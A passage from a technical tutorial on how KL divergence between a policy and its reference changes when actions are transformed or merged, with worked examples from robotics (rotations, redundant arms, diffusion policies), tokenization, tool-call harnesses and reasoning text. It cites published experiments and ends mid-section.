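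Suppose the policy draws a two-dimensional vector with mean (2, 0), the reference draws one with mean (1, 0), and every component has standard deviation 1. The KL between the vectors is 0.5 nats, and the KL between their directions is about 0.22 nats. The direction distributions still differ because the policy's longer mean makes its directions less scattered. If both means are zero and only the spreads differ, all directions are equally likely under both policies, so the KL between directions is zero.

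*Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extended the method for clipped actions to directions and other maps that merge actions. A vector's log-density is the log-density of its direction plus that of its length given the direction. If the environment responds only to direction, the length term adds noise to the gradient estimate without changing its average. Eisenach and colleagues prove that removing the length term can't increase the variance, and they give a formula for the reduction. Their work concerns gradients, but the same split explains why the KL between policies can be larger for vectors than for their directions.

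They tested the method on a task in which an agent crosses a platform without falling off. Its variance was roughly half that of the standard estimator, both before and after training. The policy trained on directions reached the maximum reward, but a Gaussian over vectors and a Gaussian over angles did not. They also trained an agent for one-on-one matches in *King of Glory*, a battle game with seven kinds of action, four of which need a direction. The new method won more often against the game's built-in opponent than the standard method did.

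### Quaternions and other descriptions of rotation

Robots often store a three-dimensional rotation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers whose squares add up to one. For a turn by angle θ, the first number is cos(θ/2) and the other three are the components of the axis multiplied by sin(θ/2). Adding a full turn to θ leaves the object in the same orientation but adds half a turn to θ/2, which flips the sign of all four numbers. A quaternion and its negative therefore describe the same rotation.

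A network's four outputs rarely have squares that add up to one, so the software divides them by their length. Since opposite quaternions represent the same rotation, every point on a line through the origin, except the origin, then gives the same rotation. Suppose the policy's outputs are centred on a unit quaternion q and the reference's on −q, with standard deviation 0.5 for each number. The KL between outputs is 2² / (2 × 0.5²) = 8 nats, but the two policies produce the same distribution of rotations.

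Requiring the first number to be non-negative removes the duplicates except at half-turns, but it makes the signs jump when a small movement crosses a half-turn. A rotation vector's direction gives the axis and its length gives the angle. It is one-to-one for angles below 180 degrees, so it avoids the problem for small turns.

Schuck, Samy and Schoellig (2025) compared such descriptions in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (SO(3) is the set of rotations). They trained simulated agents to reach a target orientation within 50 steps, using PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) or TD3. TD3 explores by adding noise and has no entropy bonus. Dense rewards measure the remaining angle at every step, while sparse rewards depend only on whether the agent is close to the target. The table gives average total rewards over 50 runs. Within each column, values nearer zero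 are better.

| Action | PPO, dense | SAC, dense | SAC, sparse | TD3, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target orientation as a matrix | −5.4 | −4.7 | −29.4 | −6.4 |
| target orientation as a quaternion | −11.5 | −5.0 | −30.2 | −9.2 |
| turn from the current orientation, as a quaternion | −22.1 | −5.0 | −29.3 | −21.6 |
| turn from the current orientation, as a rotation vector | −5.4 | −2.9 | −7.9 | −6.9 |

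The rotation vector was best or close to best in every column. It reached 69.8% success on a harder pick-and-place task, compared with 46.7% for quaternions. It did not beat quaternions on a set of robot-arm tasks with dense rewards, where the choice of description mattered less than the task.

### Why an entropy bonus fails where a KL penalty overcharges

Schuck and colleagues explain how a policy can receive an entropy bonus without varying its rotations. If four outputs have mean zero and standard deviation 1, dividing the vector they form by its length gives completely random rotations, with an average turn of about 126 degrees. If the first output's mean rises to 10, the average turn falls to about 18 degrees. The entropy of the outputs doesn't depend on their mean, so it is 5.68 nats in both cases and the bonus is the same.

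In their experiments, stronger entropy bonuses made outputs longer without making quaternion or matrix actions more diverse. They also attribute SAC's poor results with matrices and sparse rewards to the bonus, because TD3 did far better in that setting and the two algorithms did equally well with dense rewards. This comparison alone doesn't isolate the bonus's effect, since SAC and TD3 explore differently, but the tests with stronger bonuses support the explanation.

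KL doesn't have this problem. By the data processing inequality, a KL penalty on the outputs can overstate the change in rotations but never understate it, a guarantee that an entropy bonus on the outputs lacks. For example, if the reference keeps its mean at zero and the policy's mean first output moves to 10, the KL between outputs rises to 50 nats, while the KL between rotations is about 5.

Schuck and colleagues also found that converting each sampled action to a valid rotation before giving it to PPO badly hurt training. The software had stored the old policy's probability for the original sample but calculated the new policy's probability for the converted one. Suppose the outputs have mean (1, 0, 0, 0) and standard deviation 0.5, and the sample is (2, 0, 0, 0), which becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The software then calculates a log ratio of 2 even if the policy hasn't changed. KL averages the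 same log ratios, so both log-probabilities must refer to the same version of the action. Schuck and colleagues recommend giving PPO the original sample and converting it in the environment.

### Arms with spare joints

Describing a hand's position and orientation takes six numbers, but many robot arms have seven joints. Such an arm can keep its hand still while its elbow swings around, so the map from joint angles to hand pose sends many postures to the same pose.

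Suppose a policy and its reference place the hand identically, but the reference keeps the elbow up 99% of the time and the policy does so 50% of the time. The KL divergence between their joint-angle distributions is at least 1.61 nats, while the divergence between their hand-pose distributions is zero. The difference in elbow position may not matter on an open table, but inside a cabinet the lower elbow may hit a wall.

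In *Redundancy-aware Action Spaces for Robot Learning*, Mazzaglia, Backshall and colleagues (2024) show how much the surroundings affect hand-pose control. They trained a real arm by imitation on five tasks, such as taking a cup out of a cabinet and pressing a button with the elbow, and tested each method ten times per task. Policies that chose joint angles succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials. Policies that chose only the hand pose failed every trial on four tasks and succeeded in 40% on the fifth, where the arm started inside the cabinet. On eight simulated tasks without obstacles, however, hand-pose policies learned efficiently and solved every task.

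Adding the base joint's angle to the hand pose let the policy control the elbow and raised success on the real tasks to between 80% and 100%. Azimi and colleagues also command one joint separately, the seventh.

The opposite conversion, from a chosen hand pose to joint angles, is usually one-to-one. A fixed solver gives one set of joint angles for each pose, and those angles determine the pose, so KL stays the same. Targets the arm can't reach are the exception. In the simulations by Mazzaglia and colleagues, the agent stops whenever the solver fails, so all the failed targets from a given position have the same result.

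### Checks for each transformation

| Transformation | Type of change | Effect on KL | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion, rescaling, tanh | one-to-one | none | both policies use the same constants |
| Positions to increments | one-to-one, given the current position | none on the total | the sum allows for correlated coordinates |
| Clipping | merging | falls or stays the same | how often each policy saturates, and whether anything later uses the unclipped output |
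| Redrawing until within limits | a different map for each policy | can rise or fall | recalculate from the new distributions |
| Number to "open" or "close" | merging | falls or stays the same | the thresholds now in use |
| Vector to direction | merging | falls or stays the same | whether length affects speed or force |
| Four outputs to a rotation | merging of lengths and signs | falls or stays the same | both log-probabilities refer to the same version of the action |
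| Rotation vector to a rotation | one-to-one below 180 degrees | none | the largest angle the policy can output |
| Joint angles to hand pose | merging | falls or stays the same | what the elbow can hit |
| Hand pose to joint angles | one-to-one for reachable poses | none | how the software handles failed targets |

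## Classifying changes to text actions: tokens, strings and tool calls

A language model produces tokens, software joins them into text, another program may run the text as a command, and a reader may care only about its meaning. Each step usually merges actions, so KL falls or stays the same as long as the policy and the reference go through the same step. A new prompt layout or a new set of action codes changes what the model reads, so KL can rise or fall even if every old action has exactly one new name.

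| Change | What it merges | Effect on KL |
|---|---|---|
| tokens to text | different ways of dividing one string into tokens | falls or stays the same |
| text to executed operation | commands that make the software do the same thing in that situation | falls or stays the same |
| text or operation to meaning | whatever someone has chosen to treat as equivalent | falls or stays the same |
| new codes or layout in the prompt | nothing | can rise or fall |

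### Many token sequences spell the same text

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules. These rules give each string one standard, or canonical, tokenization. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "the" as a single token. But the model generates one token at a time without having to follow the joining rules, so it can also generate "t" and then "he", or "th" and then "e", which decode to the same word.

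Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 ways for GPT-2 to write "Hello, world", and the number grows exponentially with the length of the string. Decoding is therefore a merging, and the chain rule gives

token KL = string KL + average KL between the two models' choices of tokenization, given the string

where the average is over strings that the policy writes. Suppose both models always write "thanks". The reference uses the single standard token 99% of the time and the pieces "tha", "n" and "ks" 1% of the time, while the policy does so 90% and 10% of the time. The token KL is 0.144 nats and the string KL is zero.

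If neither model ever used a non-standard tokenization, decoding would be one-to-one and the two KLs would be equal. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* because they observe that trained models give non-standard sequences very low probability.

### How much probability falls on non-standard tokenizations

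The probability of a nonstandard tokenization is low at each token but adds up over a long text. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much better three GPT-2 models and three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters would predict held-out text if they could produce only standard tokenizations. Removing the nonstandard sequences and rescaling the rest raises the log-probability of every standard sequence by the same amount, −log₂ of the share of samples that are standard. The improvement was between 0.8 and 2.0 bits per string, so about 25% to 57% of samples were standard from start to finish.

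This is compatible with the observation in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) that models mostly generate standard sequences. One non-standard token makes the whole sample non-standard. If each of 256 tokens had a 0.4% chance of being non-standard, only 36% of samples would be standard.

If training removed all non-standard sequences and kept the relative probabilities of the standard ones, these shares would give a token KL from the original model of 0.55 to 1.39 nats per complete sample for the six models. Differences in tokenization would account for at most that much, because the string KL can't be negative.

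The gap can be much larger on unusual text. For one short passage from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 gives the standard tokenization only 2.7% of the passage's probability. The other tokenizations mostly group spaces and line breaks differently. If a policy always wrote this passage with the standard tokenization, tokenization alone would contribute 3.6 nats to its KL from GPT-2.

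The character-level study by Vieira and colleagues found a similar effect for Llama 3.1 8B. On 4,000 bytes of WikiText, the model's log loss was 0.66 bits per byte when they scored only the standard tokenization and 0.53 when they added up the likely alternatives, a difference of about 90 nats per thousand bytes. A policy that wrote such text only in standard form would have a token KL about that much larger than its string KL. WikiText puts spaces around punctuation and writes hyphens as "@-@", so ordinary prose may show a smaller gap.

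The gap can in principle be infinite. *Tokenization Multiplicity* proposes a sampler that blocks every token that would make the sequence non-standard. If only the reference uses this sampler, the token KL is infinite, while the string KL can stay small. If both models use it, decoding becomes one-to-one, but the KL can be higher or lower than between the original models, as with the email filter that redraws blocked actions.

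Training can also change a model's tokenization on a large scale. *FragToken* (2026) describes fine-tuning that makes a model persistently use longer, non-standard tokenizations, which makes it more expensive to run.

### Turning text back into tokens during training

Agent software often passes text between the model and the training program, which has to encode the text again. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that the new tokens can differ from those the model sampled. The training program then scores an action the model didn't take. If the policy wrote "thanks" as three tokens, with probability 0.1, and the program scores the single token, with probability 0.9, it computes a log ratio of 2.2 even though the policy hasn't changed. The new tokens also change the prompt for the model's next response.

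Encoding the text again before measuring KL causes a different error. In the "thanks" example, every sample becomes the standard token, so the program reports ln(0.90 / 0.99) = −0.095 nats, whereas the token KL is 0.144 and the string KL is zero. To get the string KL, the engineer has to add up the probabilities of all the string's tokenizations under each model.

*ProRL Agent* (2026) avoids the problem by storing the sampled tokens and their log-probabilities and passing both to the training program unchanged. It encodes only new text, such as a reply from a tool.

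### KL per token and KL per response

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The log ratio for the response is therefore a sum:

ln [ policy(response) / reference(response) ] = Σ over t of ln [ policy(token t | earlier tokens) / reference(token t | earlier tokens) ]

When we average over responses drawn from the policy, each term on the right becomes the expected KL at that position. This proves the equality that Brown and colleagues use to treat a response as either one action or many.

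Suppose the email assistant's first token determines whether it sends or waits, and its second determines the wording. The first token then contributes the coarse KL from the chain rule, 0.193 nats, and the second contributes the within-class KL, 0.105 nats.

The earlier tokens must come from the policy's own responses. If they were sampled from the reference instead, "send" would come first only half the time. The wording's KL of 0.131 nats after "send" would then get a weight of 0.5, and the sum would be 0.193 + 0.5 × 0.131 = 0.258 nats instead of 0.297. The sum must also include the decision to stop. If the policy ends its reply after one sentence 90% of the time and the reference does so 50% of the time, that decision contributes 0.368 nats.

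The average KL per token depends on the tokenizer even when the total doesn't. If "send" and "wait" are single tokens, the choice between them has a KL of 0.193 nats per token. A model that spells them letter by letter makes the same choice with its first letter, and the other three letters add nothing. The total is still 0.193 nats, but the average is 0.048 nats per token. A penalty on the average would therefore be a quarter as large for the same behaviour and coefficient.

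KL per byte is easier to compare, because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use bits per byte to compare prediction errors in *Byte Language Models* for this reason. They note that an ordinary token usually covers about four bytes, so 0.02 nats per token is roughly 0.005 nats per byte. Their byte-level models predict many bytes with near certainty, and the uncertainty is concentrated near the boundaries of word-like pieces. KL is likely to be uneven in the same way. The share of positions with almost no divergence, such as the 83% in *Sparse but Critical*, would then also depend on the tokenizer.

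A penalty on whole responses and a penalty on tokens can train a model differently even when their totals are equal. Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the gradient of the response-level KL penalizes each token for its own divergence and for the divergence of every later token. The usual token-level gradient penalizes each token only for its own divergence. If the assistant tends to use wording A after "send", the token-level penalty discourages only that wording, while the response-level penalty also discourages sending.

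The response-level gradient is correct for the objective of reward minus KL. If the wording doesn't affect the reward, the response-level and token-level versions have the same optimum, because the KL from later choices is zero there. If the reward depends on the wording, the token-level version can favour an early choice without counting the KL that later choices will need.

Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the token-level version for long reasoning and agent tasks, where they found that the response-level penalty didn't help. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on a mathematics benchmark with their method, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. But GRPO already uses a token-level penalty, and their method also slowly moves the reference toward the policy, so this gain doesn't measure the benefit of using a token-level penalty instead of a response-level one.

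### Comparing models that use different tokenizers

KL between next-token distributions requires both models to have the same token vocabulary. This is a problem when a student model learns from a teacher with a different tokenizer, or when an engineer wants to compare a new model with an old reference whose tokenizer differs. Both models still produce text, so the KL between their distributions over strings is well defined. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) trains the student on bytes for this reason.

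Vieira and colleagues calculate the probability of the next byte by adding up the probabilities of the token sequences that spell the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. For "Hello, worl" there are 36,608 such sequences, but one has 98.2% of the probability. Their algorithm keeps only the most likely groups of sequences. With eight groups, it processed about 27 bytes per second on Llama 3.1 8B, and its estimates were very close to those from a much larger search. Phan and colleagues need fewer runs of the model because they count only standard tokenizations. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) instead calculates how likely a model is to produce a text under another model's tokenization.

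Other methods compare only parts of the predictions. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the places where both tokenizers have a boundary. One of its objectives adds up KL only where a single token from one model matches a single token from the other, using their shared vocabulary. The total leaves out the rest of the text, so it isn't the KL between responses and has no fixed relation to it.

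*CSD* (2026) groups both models' predicted continuations by the text they spell, and puts all remaining probability into one extra category. If the category probabilities are exact, this merges outcomes, so the KL between the grouped distributions can't exceed the KL between the full continuations. A method that drops the extra category and rescales the others has no such guarantee.

### The policy over executed operations

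When a model uses tools, a program called a harness builds its prompt, reads its output and carries out the command. Mu and colleagues define the policy over executed operations by adding up every output that leads to the same operation:

policy(operation | situation) = Σ of model(output | prompt) over all outputs that the harness executes as that operation

The prompt is the one the harness builds for that situation. A JSON object and a function call written as text belong to the same class if they run the same query with the same arguments. Outputs that differ only in the reasoning text before the command also belong to the same class, provided that the reasoning doesn't affect what happens later.

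Suppose an email assistant can send by either of two command formats, wait, or produce a malformed command:

| Output | Reference | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| send, as JSON | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| send, as a function call | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| wait | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| malformed | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The KL depends on what the harness does with these outputs:

| What counts as an action | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| each output separately | 0.351 |
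| each operation, with failure as its own operation | 0.238 |
| each operation, with failure counted as waiting | 0.193 |
| only valid operations, with probabilities rescaled | 0.087 |

Merging the two formats removes 0.113 nats from the KL divergence. If the formats have the same effects, the optimal policy would use them in the same proportions as the reference policy, so the 0.113 nats are drift. Counting failure as waiting is correct only if failing and waiting have the same consequences. If the harness shows the model an error message after a failure, the next situation differs and the classes should stay separate.

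The last row doesn't show one of the largest changes, the fall in malformed commands from 20% to 2%. Mu and colleagues warn that discarding outputs changes the policy being measured, so they assign invalid outputs to an explicit failure or recovery action. If the harness prompts the model to try again, they count the second attempt as another decision with its own KL.

The classes can also change with the situation. A command to delete "report.txt" and one that gives the file's full path do the same thing only while the agent is working in the folder that contains the file. An engineer therefore can't always classify commands from their text alone.

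### Why new action codes can change a trained model's behaviour

Mu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the description of the operations that the model reads while keeping the operations themselves the same. They used three types of task from MiniWoB++, a set of small web pages for testing agents: ticking requested checkboxes, ticking checkboxes whose labels are synonyms of the requested words, and clicking numbered tiles in order. Each prompt contained the task, the state of the page and a menu that gave every available operation a one-letter code. The model chose an operation by producing its letter, so the next-token probabilities gave the exact policy over operations.

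They trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, then froze it and varied the prompt. Some versions reassigned the letters, and the harness interpreted them according to the new menu. Another kept the letters but reversed the order of the main fields in the prompt. The operations, rewards and optimal policy stayed the same. The table gives results on 576 tasks that they had not used for training:

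| Prompt | Success | Situations where the most likely operation changed | KL from the optimal policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 85.0% | 0% | 0.15 |
| menu written as a list | 86.0% | 9.2% | 0.23 |
| codes shifted by one place | 57.1% | 27.7% | 1.48 |
| codes in reverse order | 68.2% | 30.0% | 1.30 |
| codes shuffled at random | 67.6% | 25.3% | 1.10 |
| fields in reverse order | 19.2% | 52.0% | 4.84 |

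The last column is the KL summed over a whole task, with each later decision discounted by another 5%. It equals the return the policy lost divided by the penalty coefficient.

These results are consistent with the invariance of KL, because the theorem requires each operation to keep its probability when its name changes. Reassigning the menu's letters was a one-to-one change, but it also changed the prompt. Given the new prompt, the same weights produced different probabilities for the same operations, so the result was a different policy.

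Suppose a menu offers two letters, A for "send" and B for "wait", and the network chooses A 80% of the time. If the engineer renames the letters only in the log, after the network has chosen, the assistant still sends 80% of the time and no KL changes. If the engineer instead swaps the meanings in the prompt, the result depends on the network. One that follows the menu will choose B 80% of the time and behave as before. One that has learned to prefer the letter A will now wait 80% of the time, a KL divergence of 0.832 nats from its old behaviour.

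If the reference sends half the time, the KL from the reference is 0.193 nats both before and after this reversal. An engineer who monitored only the KL would miss the reversal, but could detect it by comparing the probabilities of matching operations under the old and new prompts.

Mu and colleagues prove a bound that supports this check. If no matching output's log-probability changes by more than a given amount, then no operation's log-probability changes by more than that amount either, so the KL between the old and new behaviour in that situation is at most that amount. With a short menu of single-token codes, an engineer can check every output.

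The reference probabilities need the same check. Mu and colleagues deliberately kept each operation's reference probability from the original prompt, but in ordinary training the frozen reference model would also read the new prompt, and its probabilities could change. If they did, the old KL figure would no longer apply to either the policy or the reference.

Ordinary text can cause the same problem. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the beginning of the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king", ending just before "one". The model continued correctly and assigned the next word a probability of 0.98. When they added a space at the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005. The standard token for this word includes the space before it, so the model had to continue from a token sequence that was rare in its training data.

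The MiniWoB++ figures come from one small model trained on one prompt format, so the drop may be larger or smaller for other models. A drop also doesn't prove that the new interface is worse. In nine other comparisons, Mu and colleagues moved trained models to interfaces that lowered their return, then trained them further. In all seven cases where the new interface allowed a higher maximum return, the retrained model beat the original.

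### Who decides which texts mean the same

KL over meanings depends on how people choose to group outputs into classes. Mu and colleagues use a strict rule for tool calls: two outputs are the same action only if the harness executes the same operation. In one checkbox task, labels are matched to the request using the benchmark's fixed list of synonyms. To compare coding agents, Mu and colleagues sort outputs into broader categories, such as inspecting files, modifying files, running commands and planning.

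Broad categories can hide important differences. "Running commands" could include both listing a folder and deleting it. If a policy switched from listing folders to deleting them, the KL over categories could still be zero, just as the confidential attachments left the KL over "send" and "wait" at zero.

An engineer could use a language model to judge whether two replies mean the same thing, but these judgments may not sort replies into classes. The model might label "by Friday" equivalent to "by the end of the week", and "by the end of the week" equivalent to "by Sunday", but not "by Friday" equivalent to "by Sunday". The merging formula requires each reply to belong to exactly one class. Distances based on similarity of meaning don't require classes, but they measure something other than KL.

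A judge that assigns each reply to one of a fixed list of meanings gives valid classes. Random mistakes by the judge act as a noisy channel, so they can't raise the KL. This holds only if the judge treats both models' replies alike, for example because it doesn't know which model wrote them.

Even careful human judges may group together replies that have different effects. A customer may react differently to a polite request and a blunt one, and a program may accept only one of two date formats. Language models can be sensitive to changes that people would consider trivial, as the reversed fields and the extra space show, so wording matters especially when one agent writes instructions for another.

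Suppose the email assistant asks a second agent to delete old drafts and can phrase the request in two ways. The second agent asks the user for confirmation 90% of the time after the first phrasing and 10% of the time after the second. The reference uses the first phrasing in 90% of requests, while the policy uses it in 10%. If the engineer treats the phrasings as equivalent, the KL is zero. But the user's chance of being asked falls from 82% under the reference to 18% under the policy, and the KL between these outcome distributions is 0.97 nats.

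The KL over the exact phrasings is 1.76 nats, which is an upper bound on the KL over outcomes. Once the phrasings are merged, the KL over the classes is not guaranteed to bound it, because the second agent responds differently to phrasings in the same class. Before merging paraphrases, an engineer can swap one for another in the same situation and check whether the rewards or later events change.

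## Classifying hidden steps: denoising, skills, reasoning text and time steps

Many agents go through hidden steps before they act. A robot policy may turn random noise into a movement, and a language model may write out reasoning before its answer. Engineers often measure KL over the whole path, the hidden steps together with the final action, because they can calculate the probability of each step but rarely the total probability of an action that many paths could produce.

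Keeping only the final action merges all the paths that end in it, so the path is a refinement of the action. The chain rule then gives

path KL = action KL + average KL between the two policies' paths to the same action

The path KL is an upper bound on the action KL, and the gap between them measures how differently the two policies reach the same action.

### Denoising steps in robot policies

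A diffusion policy learns from recorded actions. Training adds Gaussian noise to each action in stages until almost nothing of the original action remains, and a network learns to undo each stage. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly samples a slightly less noisy version of the action from a Gaussian whose mean the network predicts. The robot executes only the last sample.

Such policies can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, which a single Gaussian can't. Sanokowski and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a T-shaped block into a target position. From a starting angle of 190 degrees, the diffusion policy succeeded in 508 of 512 attempts, while a Gaussian policy succeeded in 6. The diffusion policy turned the block clockwise in 457 of its successes and counterclockwise in 51.

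The probability density of the final action is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the noisy versions that could have led to it. Each step is easy to compare because the two policies draw from Gaussians of equal variance. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) shows that the path KL is the sum of the steps' KLs, averaged over the paths the policy takes.

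Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, used this sum to fine-tune robot policies. People compared pairs of images of the robot at work, and a reward model learned their preferences. Training on that reward alone could make the robot forget its original task, so Chen and colleagues wanted to penalise the KL between the new and original policies' final movements. They had no usable formula for this KL, so they penalised the path KL instead. They report that the penalty prevented overfitting and helped preserve the robot's original abilities. Their printed objective adds the KL term to the reward, but a penalty has to be subtracted.

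A path penalty can charge for changes that never reach the robot. Suppose a reference policy produces a motor command in two steps. It draws a rough command r from N(0, 1), then draws the final command from a Gaussian with mean 0.8r and variance 0.36. The final command follows N(0, 1), because 0.8² + 0.36 = 1. A trained policy can shift the final distribution to N(0.5, 1), which is 0.125 nats away, by adding different constants to the means of the two steps:

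| Added in step 1 | Added in step 2 | KL of step 1 | KL of step 2 | Path KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.195 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 2.000 | 1.681 | 3.681 |

The robot behaves identically in all four rows, but the policy in the last row overshoots and then corrects itself, which makes its path KL almost 30 times the action KL.

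The path KL can be infinite if the denoising steps add no noise. Some samplers draw only the starting noise r at random and then follow a fixed calculation. If the reference outputs r unchanged and the policy outputs r + 0.5, the action KL is still 0.125 nats, but the path KL is infinite because the policy's paths are impossible under the reference. Sanokowski and colleagues trained with noisy steps but ran many of their evaluations with a sampler of this kind, so a path KL from training would not describe the sampler used in those evaluations.

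### Why a path penalty can have the same optimum as an action penalty

In the first row of the table, the path KL equals the action KL. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves this equality for the optimal policy under a path penalty. They train a reference diffusion policy to imitate recorded behaviour, then maximise reward minus a coefficient η times the path KL. They also prove that the optimal policy's final actions have the same distribution as they would if the penalty used the action KL.

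The proof treats every denoising step as a decision. Only the final action a earns anything, namely Q(a), the expected return from taking it and acting well afterwards. For a partly denoised action x, the best achievable score is

V(x) = η ln average of exp[ Q(a) / η ]

where the average is over the final actions that the reference would reach from x. At each step, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability of every possible next version by exp(V / η) and rescales. Together, these steps produce final actions with density proportional to reference(a) × exp[ Q(a) / η ], which is the optimum for an action penalty.

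Gao and colleagues show that the two KLs are equal by running the process backwards. They take final actions from the optimal policy and add noise to them in stages. The optimal policy's denoising steps exactly reverse this noising, and the reference policy's steps exactly reverse the same noising applied to its own actions. Given the final action, both policies therefore have the same distribution over its noisy versions, so the gap between the two KLs is zero. In the example, multiplying a command from N(0.5, 1) by 0.8 and adding noise of variance 0.36 gives a rough command with mean 0.4, as in the first row.

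Because the path and action penalties are then equal in every situation, the result extends from single actions to whole tasks. It is a case of the general rule that the best policy copies the reference in irrelevant detail, and it depends on several conditions:

- The reference must reverse the noising exactly, which a trained network only approximates.
- Both policies must start from the same Gaussian noise, and the noising must have erased every trace of the action.
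- The noisy versions must not affect the reward or later events.
- Every denoising step must have the same penalty coefficient.

The need to erase the action is easy to overlook. Suppose r in the example is the starting noise, so neither policy may change its distribution. If the reward is 0.5 per unit of command and η is 1, the optimum is N(0.5, 1) under an action penalty but only N(0.18, 1) under a path penalty, because the policy can change only the last step.

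The equal coefficients also matter. Han and colleagues allow a different coefficient at each step, and doubling the first one in the original two-step example would lower the optimal mean from 0.5 to 0.34.

Gao and colleagues tested their method on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The method averaged 94.7 on nine datasets of running, hopping and walking, against 92.9 for the best earlier method. On six maze datasets, it averaged 83.7, against 79.1. Some individual leads are uncertain, such as on one large maze, where the method was 3 points ahead with a standard deviation of 15.3.

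These scores show that the method works, but they don't test the theorem, because no version used an action penalty with the same diffusion policy. Gao and colleagues replaced the diffusion policy with Gaussian and deterministic ones on two datasets, and these simpler policies generally learned faster but often ended with lower scores.

During evaluation, the software also drew ten actions from the policy at each step and executed the one with the highest estimated value. By the best-of-n bound, the KL divergence of the executed actions' distribution from that policy can be up to ln 10 − 0.9 = 1.40 nats. The path penalty in training didn't include this selection.

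### What the gap contains before training reaches the optimum

Sanokowski and colleagues use a path KL to compare a policy with a target distribution that favours high rewards, rather than with a reference policy. They split it into three parts:

path KL = KL over sequences of executed actions + state term + diffusion term

The diffusion term is the gap from denoising, and it compares the noisy versions under the two distributions, given the executed actions and the situations in which they occurred. The state term compares the situations, given the actions. It appears when someone keeps a list of actions but discards the situations.

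The same split applies to two policies, where the state term can contain an important change. Suppose a light is on half the time. The policy turns left 90% of the time when the light is on and 10% of the time when it is off, while the reference does the opposite. Both turn left half the time overall, so the KL over turns is zero, but the KL over the light and turn together is 1.76 nats. Removing the state term here would hide a complete reversal of the policy, whereas removing the diffusion term discards only noise that the robot never executes.

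Although a small path KL guarantees a small action KL, Sanokowski and colleagues also warn that an update can lower the path KL without lowering the action KL. Suppose training changes the overshooting policy in the last row of the table so that it adds 1 in the first step and nothing in the second. Its path KL falls from 3.68 to 0.5 nats, but its action KL rises from 0.125 to 0.32.

### Skills and the controllers that carry them out

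Some policies first choose a skill, such as walking forward, and leave a lower-level controller to turn it into joint movements. Different skills can produce the same movement, so the probability of a movement is again a sum over hidden choices. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, and Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the sum by using a bound with two levels:

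action KL ≤ KL over skills + average KL over actions, given the skill

The average is over the skills that the policy picks. The right side is a path KL in which the skill is the only hidden step.

If the policy and the reference share a controller, they choose movements with the same probabilities given the skill and the situation. The second term is then zero, so only the choice of skill contributes to the bound.

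Suppose a robot has two skills. The first always steps left, and the second steps left half the time. The policy picks the first skill 80% of the time and the reference picks it 50% of the time, so the KL between their skill choices is 0.193 nats. The policy therefore steps left 90% of the time and the reference 75%, so the KL between their steps is only 0.072 nats.

Sharing a controller reduces the number of parameters to train and lets an engineer reuse skills, but it also removes protection against changes in the controller. If training continues to adjust the shared controller, "walk forward" may start to produce different movements for both the policy and the reference, so the second term stays at zero while the robot's behavior drifts. To detect this, an engineer has to compare the controller with a frozen copy.

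With separate controllers, each skill must also stand for the same behavior in both policies. If the policy's first skill always turns left and its second always turns right, while the reference's skills do the reverse, the bound is infinite even when both policies turn left equally often.

The bound can also help explain where a policy departs from its reference. In one experiment from the 2020 paper, a policy with no separate skill level controlled a simulated humanoid as it walked to a series of targets. The reference wasn't given the targets' locations. The KL stayed low while the humanoid walked and rose sharply when it turned towards a new target. If skills were recorded too, most of that KL would come from the choice of direction and little from the walking.

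*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) proves the same two-level bound for text, with a reasoning strategy as the hidden step. One term compares how often two models use each strategy, and the other compares the text they generate given that strategy.

### Reasoning text and the final answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then an answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the model's distribution over answers by adding up the probabilities of every chain of thought that leads to each answer. This generally differs from the distribution the model would give if asked to answer without thinking.

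The chain rule splits the KL over complete responses in two ways:

response KL = reasoning KL + average KL over answers, given the reasoning

response KL = answer KL + average KL over reasoning, given the answer

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses the first split to compare a model with its training data, putting the data distribution first in the KL formula. This split follows the order in which the model writes, so an engineer can calculate it by separating the token terms before the answer begins from the rest. The second split shows what merging all the reasoning would remove.

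The average KL over answers given the reasoning is easy to mistake for the answer KL. Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, or by guessing, which does so 30% of the time. The reference uses each method half the time and is right in 60% of cases. The table compares three policies that are all right in 84% of cases:

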